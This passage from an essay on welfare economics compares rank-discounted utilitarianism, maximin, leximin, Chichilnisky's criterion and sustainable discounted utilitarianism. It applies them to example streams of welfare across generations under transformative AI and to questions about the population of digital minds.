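|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early sacrifice | 14 | 9.2 | 14 | 18.8 |
| Steady | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
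| Hard transition | 11 | 4.7 | 9.5 | 17.5 |
| Boom then decline | 18 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Early extinction | 22.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $\beta = 0.5$, switching from dates to ranks reverses eight of the ten pairwise comparisons. Seven of the reversals involve early extinction or boom then decline, which drop from the top two places to the bottom two because their high levels all belong to a few generations above the floor. Early extinction also drops below boom then decline because its floor is 0, while the floor for boom then decline is 4.

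The eighth reversal is between hard transition and steady. In hard transition, discounting by date gives half the weight to generation 1, at level 10, and a quarter to generation 2, at level 4. Discounting by rank swaps those weights, which lowers hard transition's score by a quarter of the 6-unit gap, from 11 to 9.5. Early sacrifice stays ahead of both because its worst-off generation also comes first.

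With ranks, $\beta$ measures how much the planner is willing to ask of the worst-off. Early sacrifice beats steady when

$$8(1-\beta)+20\beta > 10,$$

which means $\beta > 1/6$. Someone who rejects that sacrifice must hold that a unit for the worst-off generation counts more than five times as much as a unit for every other generation put together. Hard transition beats steady only when $\beta$ exceeds about 0.53, compared with 0.375 under discounting by date.

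As $\beta$ approaches zero, the score approaches the utility of the worst-off generation, and steady comes first. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the five streams rank as they do under catching-up. *Rank-discounting and population ethics* (2017) presents these extremes as a problem for criteria that must choose one of them. Suppose all generations are equally well off, and the present one could make a sacrifice that gives every later one the same benefit. A planner who adds up utilities without discounting approves the sacrifice if there are enough later generations, however small the benefit. Under leximin, which compares the worst-off first, she never approves it. The paper credits Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden with calling both results forms of tyranny.

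Rank-discounting avoids both, because all the later generations together have a weight of $\beta$, however many there are. In the earlier transition, generation 2 falls from 10 to 4 so that later generations can live at 10.01. Catching-up favours this transition, but a rank-discounting planner rejects it unless $\beta$ is above about 0.998. At $\beta = 0.9$, she would accept the same fall if later generations rose to 20.

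Zuber and Asheim also answer Chichilnisky's charge of dictatorship. At $\beta = 0.5$, early sacrifice beats early extinction by 14 to 0. Suppose instead that humanity in early sacrifice died out after some finite number of generations, however large, and that the extinct world revived at that point and stayed at a welfare level of 30 forever. Early sacrifice would then score 0 and the revived world more than 0, reversing the order. The order of these two streams therefore isn't settled by any finite number of early generations.

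### Sharing a loss between generations

The weights favour equality even if utility is linear. The even split (7, 7, 20, 20, …) has the same total as hard transition, so catching-up with linear utility ranks the two equally. At $\beta = 0.5$, rank-discounting scores the even split at 10.25 and hard transition at 9.5. Steady scores 10, so the planner would accept the transition if two generations split the loss evenly but reject it if one generation bore it all. Discounting by date reverses the ranking of the two transitions, scoring hard transition at 11 and the even split at 10.25, because the even split takes 3 units from generation 1.

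Zuber and Asheim show that transferring well-being from a richer generation to a poorer one never makes a stream worse, provided two conditions hold. The richer generation must remain at least as well off as the poorer one, and an extra unit of well-being must never be worth more than $1/\beta$ times as much utility at a higher level as at a lower one. At $\beta = 0.5$, for example, a unit could be worth up to twice as much utility to the richer generation without the transfer making the stream worse. A planner can express a stronger aversion to inequality by lowering $\beta$ or by making $u$ more curved. The two aren't interchangeable, because the weights set by $\beta$ depend only on the order of generations, while $u$ depends only on their levels of well-being.

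### When the next generation reconsiders

Hard transition and steady both start at 10, so a stationary ranking would order them the same way with or without the first generation. At $\beta = 0.5$, rank-discounting does not:

| Starting point | Hard transition | Steady |
|---|---|---|
| From generation 1 | 9.5 | 10 |
| From generation 2 | 12 | 10 |

Adding generation 1, with its level of 10, to the front of (4, 20, 20, …) lowers the stream's value by 2.5 points, because the 10 ranks second and moves every 20 down one rank. Adding it to the front of the steady stream doesn't change that stream's value.

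Suppose generation 1 adopts a moratorium on AI that would keep everyone at 10. Generation 2 applies the same criterion to the streams ahead of it and lifts the moratorium. Generation 2 itself suffers the fall to 4 that it chooses, so this reversal is less troubling than one in which a generation imposes a loss on another. But it can still waste resources. If setting up the moratorium lowers generation 1's welfare by half a unit, the plan scores 9.75 and still beats the transition. Once generation 2 lifts the moratorium, the outcome is (9.5, 4, 20, 20, …), which is worse under Strong Pareto than allowing the transition from the start.

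When a transition means a single poor generation followed by lasting abundance, and the alternative is steady, generation 2 may favour a transition that generation 1 rejects but will never cancel one that generation 1 favours. Moratoriums are therefore the plans that generation 2 might abandon. The conflict disappears if the two generations can share the loss, since generation 1 prefers (7, 7, 20, 20, …) to the steady alternative, and so does generation 2 when its turn comes.

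A society could remove the inconsistency by counting past generations when it ranks future streams. Generation 2 would then include its parents' level of 10, score the transition at 9.5 and keep the moratorium. But the choice would depend on how many past generations were counted. With two at 10, the transition scores 8.25, and a long enough comfortable past would rule it out at any $\beta$. Whether people who are beyond help should have that influence is discussed later. Asheim and colleagues point out that, if the past counts, the worst-off rule makes all futures equally good whenever some past generation lived below every level now possible.

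Asheim and colleagues prefer that each generation judge only the future and choose the best plan that its successors will actually follow. They think a non-stationary ranking is not irrational as long as the planner knows about the problem and allows for it. But a generation's expectations can then justify a bad plan. Suppose every generation expects its successors to consume their capital until almost nothing is left. The long-run floor is then zero whatever the present generation does, so the criterion ranks all its choices equally, including consuming its own share of the capital. Likewise, a generation convinced that its successors will build a fatal AI would have no reason under this criterion for restraint. Asheim and colleagues would exclude such outcomes by requiring generations to settle on the best plan that they can all sustain, but this requirement has to come from outside the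 criterion.

### A discount rate that can turn negative

Ranks also change how a planner values a small transfer of consumption over time. Let $r_t$ be the rank of generation $t$, counted from the worst-off, and suppose that no two generations tie and that all those involved live below the long-run floor. One more unit of consumption for generation $t$ then adds $(1-\beta)\beta^{r_t-1}u'(x_t)$ to the score. If a unit taken from generation 1 grows at a rate $\rho_t$ per period, the transfer breaks even when

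$$\beta^{r_1-1}u'(x_1) = e^{\rho_t(t-1)}\,\beta^{r_t-1}u'(x_t).$$

Write $\delta = -\ln\beta$ and let $g_t$ be the average growth rate of consumption between the two dates. With $u'(c) = c^{-\eta}$, taking logarithms gives

$$\rho_t = \frac{r_t-r_1}{t-1}\,\delta + \eta g_t.$$

If consumption always rises, generation $t$ is $t-1$ ranks above generation 1, so the fraction equals 1 and the formula becomes the standard $\delta + \eta g$. The two criteria therefore give the same discount rate in a future of uninterrupted AI-driven growth.

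If generation $t$ is poorer than generation 1, both terms are negative. If we read the levels in hard transition as consumption, generation 2 has rank 1 and generation 1 has rank 2. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\eta = 1$, a unit of consumption for generation 2 is worth five units for generation 1, which is a discount rate of about −5.4% a year over 30 years. Discounting by date with the same parameters gives −0.7%, because the time discount cancels most of the effect of generation 2's poverty.

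Zuber and Asheim apply the formula to a dispute over climate policy. The economist William Nordhaus, who favours tightening emissions controls gradually, uses $\delta$ = 1.5% a year and $\eta$ = 2. Nicholas Stern, whose review called for strong immediate action, uses $\delta$ = 0.1% and $\eta$ = 1. The table applies both pairs to growth of 1.75% a year and to a fall of 1% a year followed by a permanent jump to above the starting level.

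| Parameters | Growth, by date or rank | Fall, by date | Fall, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 5.0% | −0.5% | −3.5% |
| Stern | 1.85% | −0.9% | −1.1% |

Under discounting by date, Stern's values give the future more weight in both cases. Under discounting by rank, Nordhaus's values give it far more weight if the future is poorer, because a high $\delta$ means strong concern for whoever is worst off. Zuber and Asheim count this as an advantage, since both parameters then measure aversion to inequality. In the usual formula, a high $\delta$ means treating generations unequally while a high $\eta$ means caring about equality, so it is unclear what rate an egalitarian should choose.

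A planner therefore needs to forecast who will be poor before choosing a discount rate. For an investment that helps people in 2070, she should use a high rate if AI has made them rich and a negative rate if it has eliminated their livelihoods and nothing has replaced those livelihoods. If consumption falls and never recovers, the formula no longer applies, because people alive today are above the floor and receive no weight.

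Research on a closely related criterion suggests that the difference can matter in practice. Under sustainable discounted utilitarianism, a planner discounts future utility if and only if the future is better off than the present. In *Climate policy under sustainable discounted utilitarianism*, Dietz and Asheim used this criterion to analyze risk in DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy. They found that the future could be worse off than the present if emissions continued as usual. Willingness to pay for emissions cuts was then higher than under ordinary discounting, sometimes by a lot, and strict schedules of cuts raised welfare even at a fairly high discount rate.

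### Saving and growth

In the Ramsey growth model, society divides each period's output between consumption and investment, and each addition to capital raises output by less than the one before. Under discounting by date, capital approaches the level at which

$$\beta\,(1+f'(k)) = 1,$$

where $f'(k)$ is the extra output from one more unit of capital. A society that starts below this level saves and grows. One that starts above it consumes some of its capital, and its descendants end up poorer.

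Zuber and Asheim show that a rank-discounting society follows the same growth path if it starts below the level, but keeps consumption constant forever if it starts above it, so consumption never declines. In this model people can store goods without loss, so if a plan made an early generation richer than a later one, the two could swap consumption levels. Delaying consumption would also leave more capital in use in the meantime, and society could use the extra output to raise welfare.

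With $\beta = 0.5$ and 30-year generations, growth stops once the return on capital falls to about 2.3% a year. With $\beta = 0.9$, it continues until the return reaches 0.35%. A society more averse to inequality therefore stops growing sooner and ends up with lower consumption. Only $\beta$ affects where growth stops, while the shape of $u$ affects how quickly society gets there. If AI raised the return on capital from 2% to 10%, a society with $\beta = 0.5$ that had stopped growing would have reason to start saving again.

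In the Dasgupta-Heal-Solow model, mentioned earlier, capital must replace a dwindling resource, and discounting by date ends in decline. Under rank-discounting, consumption is either constant from the start or grows for a while and then stays constant. Consumption never falls under the best plans in either model, so time inconsistency doesn't affect these plans. A society that revisits its plan finds that the rest of it is still the best option.

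Asheim (2016), in *Sustainable growth*, also considers an economy in which output is proportional to capital, as it might be if machines did all the work. Suppose each unit of capital becomes 1.8 units over a generation, $\beta = 0.5$ and utility is logarithmic. Discounting by date gives the first generation consumption equal to 90% of the initial capital, and consumption then falls by 10% each generation. Rank-discounting gives every generation 80% of that capital, which is less for the first two generations and more for all the others. If each unit became 3 units instead, consumption would rise by half each generation under both criteria.

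Asheim compares seven criteria across these economies, asking whether each one picks a single plan that later generations will keep to, wastes nothing, adjusts growth to the technology and leaves nobody in the future worse off than the present. Rank-discounting, sustainable discounted utilitarianism and Guillermo Calvo's criterion pass in every economy. Calvo's criterion maximises the lowest discounted total that any generation sees ahead of it. Undiscounted utilitarianism fails because some Ramsey economies have no best plan under it. For example, if output is proportional to capital to the power 0.3, a best plan exists only when $\eta$ is above 3.3.

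The last of Asheim's tests nearly assumes its conclusion, since anyone who thinks decline is sometimes acceptable will not object to a criterion that allows it. The models also leave out much of what makes AI policy hard. In them, welfare never has to fall, there is no risk of extinction, and a society can always save for its successors. The choice between the hard-transition and steady futures, where time inconsistency appears, never arises.

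### What the criterion ignores

Early extinction scores 0 however good its first two generations are, and would still score 0 with two million generations instead of two. So a policy that could only postpone extinction would have no value. If humanity is certain to die out eventually and the stream records the generations that never live as zeros, every future scores 0 and the criterion can't guide any choice. The version of rank-discounting for populations of different sizes does not need those zeros.

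The problem is milder without extinction, but it remains. Boom then decline ties with a world at 4 from the beginning. So does the alternating world (20, 4, 20, 4, …), even though infinitely many of its generations gain 16 units and none loses. The infinite horizon is part of the cause. If boom then decline ended after ten generations and $\beta$ were 0.99, the three boom generations would carry 29% of the weight. If it ended after a thousand, they would carry about a millionth, which a planner who finds zero weight unacceptable would hardly accept either.

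The criterion even violates Weak Pareto, which requires a stream to be better if every generation gains. In the slowly declining stream (20, 12, 8, 6, 5, …), each generation is half as far above 4 as the one before. Every generation is better off than in (4, 4, 4, …), but both streams score 4 because welfare in the first approaches 4 without falling below it. Gradual disempowerment could produce such a decline, and a planner using this criterion would be indifferent between it and an immediate drop to 4.

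Zuber and Asheim acknowledge the conflict and trace it to strong anonymity, using a pair of streams like these:

- (10, 20, 7.5, 22.5, 6, 24, …)
- (7.5, 10, 6, 20, 5, 22.5, …)

Every generation is better off in the first stream, but both streams contain the same welfare levels (10, 7.5, 6, 5 and so on downwards, and 20, 22.5, 24 and so on upwards), so one is a reordering of the other. Any criterion that treats all reorderings as equally good must rank them equally. This defence does not apply to the slow decline, because it is not a reordering of the constant stream. The tie there also depends on the discounting conditions that Zuber and Asheim chose to keep.

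They reply more broadly that the criterion still responds to any generation with only finitely many others below it. Earlier numerical criteria with strong anonymity were less responsive. Toyotaka Sakai's, for example, depends only on the highest and lowest levels that keep returning in the long run, so no finite group of generations can affect it. In the growth models, the problematic streams are also never the best ones available. That is reassuring if society can save its way out of a decline, but less so if the only options are a boom that ends badly and something worse.

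Zuber and Asheim concede that time inconsistency may cause problems outside their two models. They also concede that when the future is uncertain, losing stationarity rules out recursive methods, which solve a long problem one period at a time. Decisions about AI involve this kind of uncertainty, and a separate version of rank-discounting deals with risk.

The theorem also covers only bounded streams, in which well-being has an upper limit. To handle the growth models, Zuber and Asheim extend the formula to unbounded streams whose scores are finite. Fast growth can still make the sum infinite, as it can under discounting by date.

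## Protecting the worst-off and the distant future

Rank-discounting gives the worst-off generation the most weight, but large enough gains to others can still outweigh that generation's losses. Four other criteria protect the worst-off or the distant future. Economists have applied them mainly to growth, natural resources and climate, so the scores below are calculated from their definitions. The calculations use linear utility, β = 0.5 and, in the last two columns, equal weight on each part of the criterion.

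| Stream | Maximin | Sustainable discounted utilitarianism | Mixed Bentham-Rawls | Chichilnisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Early sacrifice | 8 | 14 | 11 | 17 |
| Hard transition | 4 | 11 | 7.5 | 15.5 |
| Boom then decline | 4 | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| Early extinction | 0 | 0 | 11.25 | 11.25 |

### Maximin and leximin

**Maximin** is the formal name for the worst-off rule:

$$W(x) = \inf_t u(x_t).$$

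The symbol "inf" stands for the lowest value or, if values keep falling towards a limit without reaching it, for that limit. Steady comes first because no generation falls below 10. Early extinction comes last only because the stream assigns zero to generations that never live. If the planner left them out, the worst-off people would be at 30 and early extinction would come first.

Maximin is complete and continuous and satisfies strong anonymity, but it violates Strong Pareto, separability and stationarity. It ranks the "hard transition" and "boom then decline" futures as equally good, although only one generation has a welfare level of 4 in the first and infinitely many do in the second.

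**Leximin** breaks such ties by comparing the next worst-off generation, then the one after that. If the future is endless, a planner can apply it to the first T generations and check whether the result stays the same from some T on. After four generations, boom then decline is ahead of hard transition, because its levels from lowest to highest are 4, 20, 20, 20, compared with 4, 10, 20, 20. From the fifth generation on, the second-worst generation in boom then decline is also at 4, so hard transition ranks higher. The full ranking, from best to worst, is steady, early sacrifice, hard transition, boom then decline and early extinction.

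This version of leximin satisfies Strong Pareto, finite anonymity and stationarity. It violates continuity, because it ranks (9.99, 20, 20, …) below steady but (10, 20, 20, …) above it. It is also incomplete. It cannot rank a world that repeats the block 20, 4, 4, 20 forever against one that repeats 4, 20, 20, 4, because the world that is ahead keeps changing as more generations are counted.

### Hammond Equity in an endless future

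Leximin rests on **Hammond Equity**, a condition that Peter Hammond proposed in 1976. Suppose a stream changes so that a poorer generation gains, a richer one loses but stays richer, and all others keep the same level. Hammond Equity requires the new stream to be at least as good as the old one. For example, (6, 5, 20, 20, …) must be at least as good as hard transition (10, 4, 20, 20, …), although generation 1 loses four units and generation 2 gains only one. The Pigou-Dalton principle covers only transfers that lose nothing, such as a move to (8, 6, 20, 20, …). A stricter version of Hammond Equity, **Strong Equity**, requires the new stream to be strictly better. Dubey and Laguzzi (2021), in *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams*, trace it to Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, who called it an "extremist equity axiom".

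If the future is finite, Hammond Equity and Strong Pareto force the planner to put the worst-off first. With three generations, they make (10, 10, 10) better than (8, 20, 20) as follows:

- (8.5, 9, 20) is at least as good as (8, 20, 20), because generation 1 gains half a unit at generation 2's expense and stays poorer.
- (8.7, 9, 9) is at least as good as (8.5, 9, 20), because generation 1 gains again, this time at generation 3's expense.
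- (10, 10, 10) is better than (8.7, 9, 9), because everyone gains.

The argument needs one step for each richer generation, so it can't be completed in an endless future, and Hammond Equity alone then gives much weaker protection. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity axioms*, note that ranking streams by their long-run floor satisfies Hammond Equity, since changing two generations' welfare never changes that floor. Under this ranking, the early sacrifice and hard transition streams score 20 and the steady stream scores 10, because what the early generations suffer doesn't affect the score.

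Their 2021 paper explores a stronger condition that allows infinitely many transfers at once. It could favour (15, 6, 15, 6, …), where each rich generation helps its poorer neighbour, over (20, 4, 20, 4, …). But if welfare can take any value between 0 and 1, no ranking satisfies the general form of this condition.

According to the 2026 paper, a planner can write down a complete ranking that satisfies Strong Equity and Strong Pareto if every set of possible welfare levels has a lowest member, as with whole numbers from zero up. To compare two streams, she takes one threshold at a time, starting from the lowest, and checks the generations against it in order of date. As soon as she finds a generation that is above the threshold in only one stream, she ranks that stream higher.

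This rule ranks steady first and early sacrifice second among the example streams, as leximin does. But it ranks boom then decline above hard transition, because the first generation with welfare 4 is generation 4 in boom then decline and generation 2 in hard transition. The infinitely many poor generations that follow in boom then decline do not affect the ranking. The rule is complete and explicit, but it violates finite anonymity.

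If welfare levels can keep getting lower without reaching a lowest one, as in 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, nobody can explicitly describe a complete ranking that satisfies Strong Equity and monotonicity. No numerical function satisfies both Hammond Equity and Strong Pareto if there are more than three possible levels, and the five example streams already use six.

If Strong Equity is the only requirement, a numerical function can satisfy it exactly when the possible welfare levels can be put in a numbered list. Dubey and Laguzzi give an explicit function for seven levels. It scores a generation highest at any of the three middle levels, so raising a generation from the middle to the top lowers the score. Strong Equity permits this because it favors narrower gaps between generations and doesn't by itself imply that higher welfare is better.

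### Sacrifices by the worst-off

Fleurbaey and Tungodden's charge of tyranny against leximin also applies to maximin, since both forbid any sacrifice by a generation that would become the worst-off. If generation 1 gave up a hundredth of a unit so that AI could raise every later generation to 1,000, both maximin and leximin would still choose steady. A poor society that followed either rule would never save to escape poverty if saving made the first generation even poorer.

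A defender of maximin can reply that benefits to many people don't add up to a benefit that anyone enjoys, so a planner should compare individual lives instead of totals. But in the choice between steady and early sacrifice, this comparison also counts against maximin. Under steady, everyone lives at 10, so later generations are no better off than generation 1. Maximin still requires each person in those later generations to forgo 10 units so that someone in generation 1 can keep 2. The defender must therefore hold that only the final level matters, however much each person gains or loses.

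John Rawls made the position of the worst-off central to justice within a society but did not apply the same principle between generations. Figuieres, Long and Tidball (2016), in *The Mixed Bentham-Rawls Intertemporal Choice Criterion and Rawls’ Just Savings Principle*, explain that he saw no way for later generations to help the least fortunate earlier one. They suggest that the principle might still apply when it calls for earlier generations to help later ones. A future of boom then decline is such a case, since the rich generations come first.

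Rawls proposed a **just savings principle** instead. Each generation saves until society can support just institutions and basic liberties, and after that it need only preserve them. He gave no formula or savings rate. His principle may or may not require early sacrifice, depending on whether a society at 10 already has secure, just institutions. If it does, generation 1 has no duty to make its descendants richer, though it may have a duty to pay for AI safety measures that keep those institutions from collapsing.

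Another reply is that people care about their children. Suppose a generation's well-being is three-quarters of its own level plus one-quarter of the next generation's. Generation 1 then scores 11 in early sacrifice and 10 in steady, so maximin ranks early sacrifice higher. But maximin still ranks hard transition below steady, because generation 1 scores 8.5 there, since its children do badly, and generation 2 scores 8. The ranking also depends on how much people care about their children, so a generation indifferent to its children would owe them nothing.

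Sometimes the present generation can pass on part of the cost. If it paid for safety work by leaving slightly less capital to its successors, the result might be (10, 18, 20, 20, …). Maximin ranks this equal to steady, and leximin ranks it higher. The objection therefore applies most strongly to losses that the present generation cannot shift to later ones, such as years of delay in a medical advance.

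### Mixing concern for the worst-off with discounting

Francisco Alvarez-Cuadrado and Ngo Van Long introduced the **mixed Bentham-Rawls criterion** in 2009. It adds a maximin term to a discounted sum:

$$W(x) = \theta \inf_t u(x_t) + (1-\theta)(1-\beta)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\beta^{t-1}u(x_t), \qquad 0<\theta<1.$$

Figuieres and colleagues write the discounted part in continuous time and omit the factor 1 − β, which is included here to put both parts on the same scale. They report that the criterion is complete, satisfies Strong Pareto and avoids dictatorship by either the present or the future. It violates finite anonymity because the discounted part favours early generations.

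The maximin term responds strongly to disasters at any date. If one generation in early sacrifice fell to zero, even a million generations from now, the score would drop from 11 to about 7, whereas a gain for that generation would add almost nothing.

At equal weights, however, early extinction comes first, because its two generations at 30 dominate the discounted half. Early extinction ranks below steady only when θ exceeds about 0.56, and boom then decline only when θ exceeds about 0.57. Early sacrifice beats steady as long as θ is below two-thirds. A planner with β = 0.5 who wants to rank early sacrifice above steady and both disasters below it must therefore choose θ between about 0.57 and two-thirds. With β = 0.9, early sacrifice comes first and early extinction last even at equal weights.

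In growth models, the criterion performs better than these scores suggest. Figuieres and colleagues prove that it leaves a smaller gap in living standards between the richest and poorest generations than ordinary discounting does. In their worked example, a larger θ makes the poorest generations better off and lengthens an initial phase in which everyone lives equally well. They also show that if there is a single best path for capital, it never rises and then falls. But they assume the economy follows the same rules at every date, and transformative AI would change those rules.

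The criterion also violates stationarity. At θ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, early sacrifice scores 9.2 and steady scores 10. If a generation at 4 came before both streams, the worst level would be 4 in each, so the ranking would depend only on the discounted part, which is higher for early sacrifice. A poor generation would thus want its children to make a sacrifice that the children would refuse if they applied the same criterion to their own future.

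### A separate term for the long run

Chichilnisky's criterion replaces the maximin term with the level at which the stream settles:

$$W(x) = \theta \lim_{t\to\infty} u(x_t) + (1-\theta)(1-\beta)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\beta^{t-1}u(x_t).$$

The limit term prevents a dictatorship of the present, and the discounted term prevents a **dictatorship of the future**, in which only infinitely distant generations matter, as they do under long-run averages. The criterion satisfies Strong Pareto but violates finite anonymity and stationarity.

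Early sacrifice and hard transition score much higher here than under the mixed Bentham-Rawls criterion, because their poor generations come early and don't affect the limit. The other three streams settle at their lowest level, so they score the same under both. Steady comes last at equal weights, below a world that dies out after two generations. Giving the distant future some weight therefore doesn't ensure that a planner will prefer survival to extinction.

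It also does not ensure that later generations will keep to a plan. Suppose generation 1 has a welfare level of 10, and its successors could either stay at that level or start a boom that ends in decline. Generation 1 scores the boom path (10, 20, 20, 20, 4, 4, …) at 9 and the steady path at 10, so it chooses the steady path. Generation 2 then scores the boom at 11 and starts it, because the discounted benefits are now one generation closer while the weight on the long run is unchanged.

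Some choices have no best plan under this criterion. Suppose everyone lives at 14, and at any time one generation can fall to 4 so that all later ones live at 20. Making the change at once scores 16. Waiting one generation scores 16.5, waiting two scores 16.75, and each further delay raises the score towards 17. But never making the change scores only 14, so the planner must make it at some point, even though waiting another generation would always score higher.

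For welfare streams that don't converge, Chichilnisky's criterion needs a generalised limit, a rule that extends ordinary limits to such streams. A common requirement is that dropping the first generation doesn't change this limit. The alternating world (20, 4, 20, 4, …) then has a generalised limit of 12, whichever level comes first. But Khan and Stinchcombe (2023) show in *Intergenerational equity and sustainability* that this requirement can still let a planner neglect the far future.

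In a future of 20,000 generations where each has 0.999 times the weight of the one before, neighbouring generations count almost equally, yet the first 10,000 carry more than 99.99% of the total weight. If the factor approaches 1 while the number of generations grows fast enough, both the difference between neighbours and the later half's share of the weight approach zero.

Khan and Stinchcombe avoid this by requiring the planner to be indifferent to swapping the early and late halves of ever longer finite futures. Their criterion depends only on the share of generations at each welfare level, and it uses a curved utility function if the planner dislikes inequality. They argue that its trade-offs look more sensible than those of some "Rawlsian" criteria. But a single generation is a zero share of an endless future, so the early sacrifice and hard transition example streams tie.

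### Hammond Equity for the Future

Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden use a condition called **Hammond Equity for the Future**, which protects later generations only when they are worse off than the present one. It applies to streams in which everyone after generation 1 lives at the same level. If generation 1 gives something up, all later generations gain equally, and generation 1 is still better off than they are, the new stream must be at least as good as the original.

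For example, (12, 5, 5, …) must be at least as good as (20, 4, 4, …). At β = 0.5, discounting by date violates this condition because it scores the first stream at 8.5 and the second at 12. With equal weights, the mixed Bentham-Rawls and Chichilnisky criteria also violate it, each scoring the streams at 6.75 and 8. Zuber and Asheim's criterion satisfies it, with scores of 5 and 4.

The condition is easier to accept than ordinary Hammond Equity. Generation 1's loss is finite, while the gains go to infinitely many poorer generations, so a planner who adds up welfare without discounting would also approve of the sacrifice. The condition does not rule out early sacrifices that benefit richer later generations.

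However, when combined with continuity and monotonicity, Hammond Equity for the Future gives the present generation no weight if all later generations are equally well off and poorer than the present one. The condition makes (4.02, 4.01, 4.01, …) at least as good as (20, 4, 4, …), and this remains true as the levels in the first stream approach 4. By continuity, (4, 4, 4, …) is then at least as good as (20, 4, 4, …). Monotonicity implies the reverse, so the two streams tie. Keeping both continuity and Hammond Equity for the Future therefore means giving up Strong Pareto.

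### Ignoring the present when it is better off

**Sustainable discounted utilitarianism**, which Asheim and Mitra proposed, applies this idea one generation at a time. Let $x_1$ be the present generation's level and $x'$ the stream that follows it. The value of the whole stream is

$$W(x) = \begin{cases}(1-\beta)u(x_1)+\beta W(x') & \text{if } u(x_1)\le W(x'),\\ W(x') & \text{if } u(x_1)>W(x').\end{cases}$$

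The present counts in the usual way if it is no better off than the future, and otherwise it does not count. If a stream eventually becomes constant, the planner can calculate its value by working backwards from the constant part, whose value is the utility of its level.

In hard transition, the future from generation 3 on has a value of 20. Generation 2's level is 4, which is below 20, so it counts, and the future from generation 2 on has a value of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 12. Generation 1's level of 10 is below 12, so it counts too, and the whole stream scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 11. In boom then decline, the future from generation 4 on has a value of 4. Each boom generation's level is above 4, so none of them counts and the stream scores 4.

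Sustainable discounted utilitarianism gives hard transition a score of 11 and ranks it above steady, whereas rank-discounting gives it 9.5 and ranks it below. Sustainable discounted utilitarianism compares generation 1 with the value of its whole future, so generation 1 keeps the half of the weight that rank-discounting gives to generation 2. Hard transition therefore beats steady at the same values of β as under ordinary discounting.

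Unlike rank-discounting, the criterion satisfies stationarity. Generation 2 scores hard transition at 12 and steady at 10, so it agrees with generation 1 and carries out the transition. But the criterion violates finite anonymity as well as Strong Pareto. If generation 1 lived at 4 and generation 2 at 10, with everyone later still at 20, hard transition would score 9.5 instead of 11. The planner would therefore accept the transition if generation 2 fell to 4, but reject it if generation 1 did.

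## When AI changes how many people exist

The criteria so far compare streams in which the same generations exist and only their levels of well-being differ. AI could also change who exists. Human extinction would prevent every later generation, and companies could create very large numbers of **digital minds**, computer systems whose lives might go well or badly for them. The example streams handle neither case properly, because they treat people who never live as having zero well-being and give each generation a single number regardless of its size.

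Comparing such futures requires a criterion that can rank lists of well-being with different lengths. The list $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ gives the lifetime well-being of everyone who ever lives. Its length $n$ can differ between futures, and zero still represents a neutral life. Strong Pareto can't rank two lists of different lengths, because some people in the longer one have no counterpart in the shorter one.

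### Four population criteria

**Total utilitarianism** adds up everyone's utility, counting a neutral life as zero. **Average utilitarianism** divides that sum by $n$. **Critical-level utilitarianism** subtracts the utility of a critical level $c$ from each person's utility before adding:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(u(x_i)-u(c)\bigr).$$

A new person at exactly $c$ leaves this score unchanged, and a new person below $c$ lowers it. Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, combine the critical level with weights that depend on rank. Their **rank-discounted critical-level utilitarianism** sorts people from worst-off to best-off and scores the population at

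$$\sum_{r=1}^{n}\beta^{r}\bigl(u(x_{[r]})-u(c)\bigr), \qquad 0<\beta<1.$$

The lowest rank has weight $\beta$ here, whereas the earlier formula for generations gave it $1-\beta$. This changes the scores but not the rankings.

Suppose three people each have a lifetime level of 10, and a company could create ten digital minds, each with a lifetime level of 1. The table gives the scores with linear utility. The critical-level sum uses $c = 2$, and the rank-discounted sum uses $\beta = 0.9$ and $c = 0$.

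| Criterion | Three people at 10 | With ten minds at 1 | Level the minds need for the score to rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 30 | 40 | Above 0 |
| Average | 10 | 3.1 | Above 10 |
| Critical-level | 24 | 14 | Above 2 |
| Rank-discounted | 24.4 | 14.4 | Above 2.71 |

Only total utilitarianism favours creating the minds. The rank-discounted sum falls even though every new life is worth living and the critical level is zero. The ten minds add 5.9 points, but they occupy the ten lowest ranks and move the three people to ranks 11, 12 and 13. This reduces the people's combined contribution by 15.9 points, from 24.4 to 8.5.

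The break-even level of 2.71 is the same for one new mind as for a thousand, but it depends on how many people already exist. If $N$ people live at 10, the level is $10(1-\beta^N)$. With fifty people instead of three, a new mind would have to live at about 9.95 to avoid lowering the score.

### How many minds, and how well off

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) projects that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. Its median estimate for 2035, based on likely uses such as virtual friends and assistants, is about 250 million, but the top of its 95% range is about 20 billion. Shiller counts systems with traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn. These traits make a system a candidate for moral concern, but he doesn't claim that the systems would have any welfare.

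Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, define digital minds more strictly, requiring subjective experience and roughly the welfare capacity of a human. They surveyed 67 experts, whose median probability that such a mind will exist by 2050 was 50%. Asked to assume that the first one is a machine-learning system created by 2040, the experts gave a median estimate of five more years for digital minds to match the welfare capacity of a billion humans. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

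Welfare capacity measures how much a mind can gain or lose, not how well it lives. The experts disagreed on whether the minds' welfare would be positive overall, though they leaned slightly towards yes. All four scores would fall if the ten minds in the example lived at −1 and rise if they lived at 20, but the choice of criterion matters for lives in between.

How a planner separates one mind from another also matters. Shiller points out that one model on one cluster of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, and he counts each friend as an individual. Suppose the ten minds at 1 are instead one mind with a lifetime level of 10. The population's total is 40 either way, but the average rises from 3.1 to 10, the critical-level sum from 14 to 32 and the rank-discounted sum from 14.4 to 31. A planner who uses any of these last three criteria must therefore settle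 a question about personal identity that a total utilitarian can skip, at least when utility is linear.

### The Repugnant and Very Sadistic Conclusions

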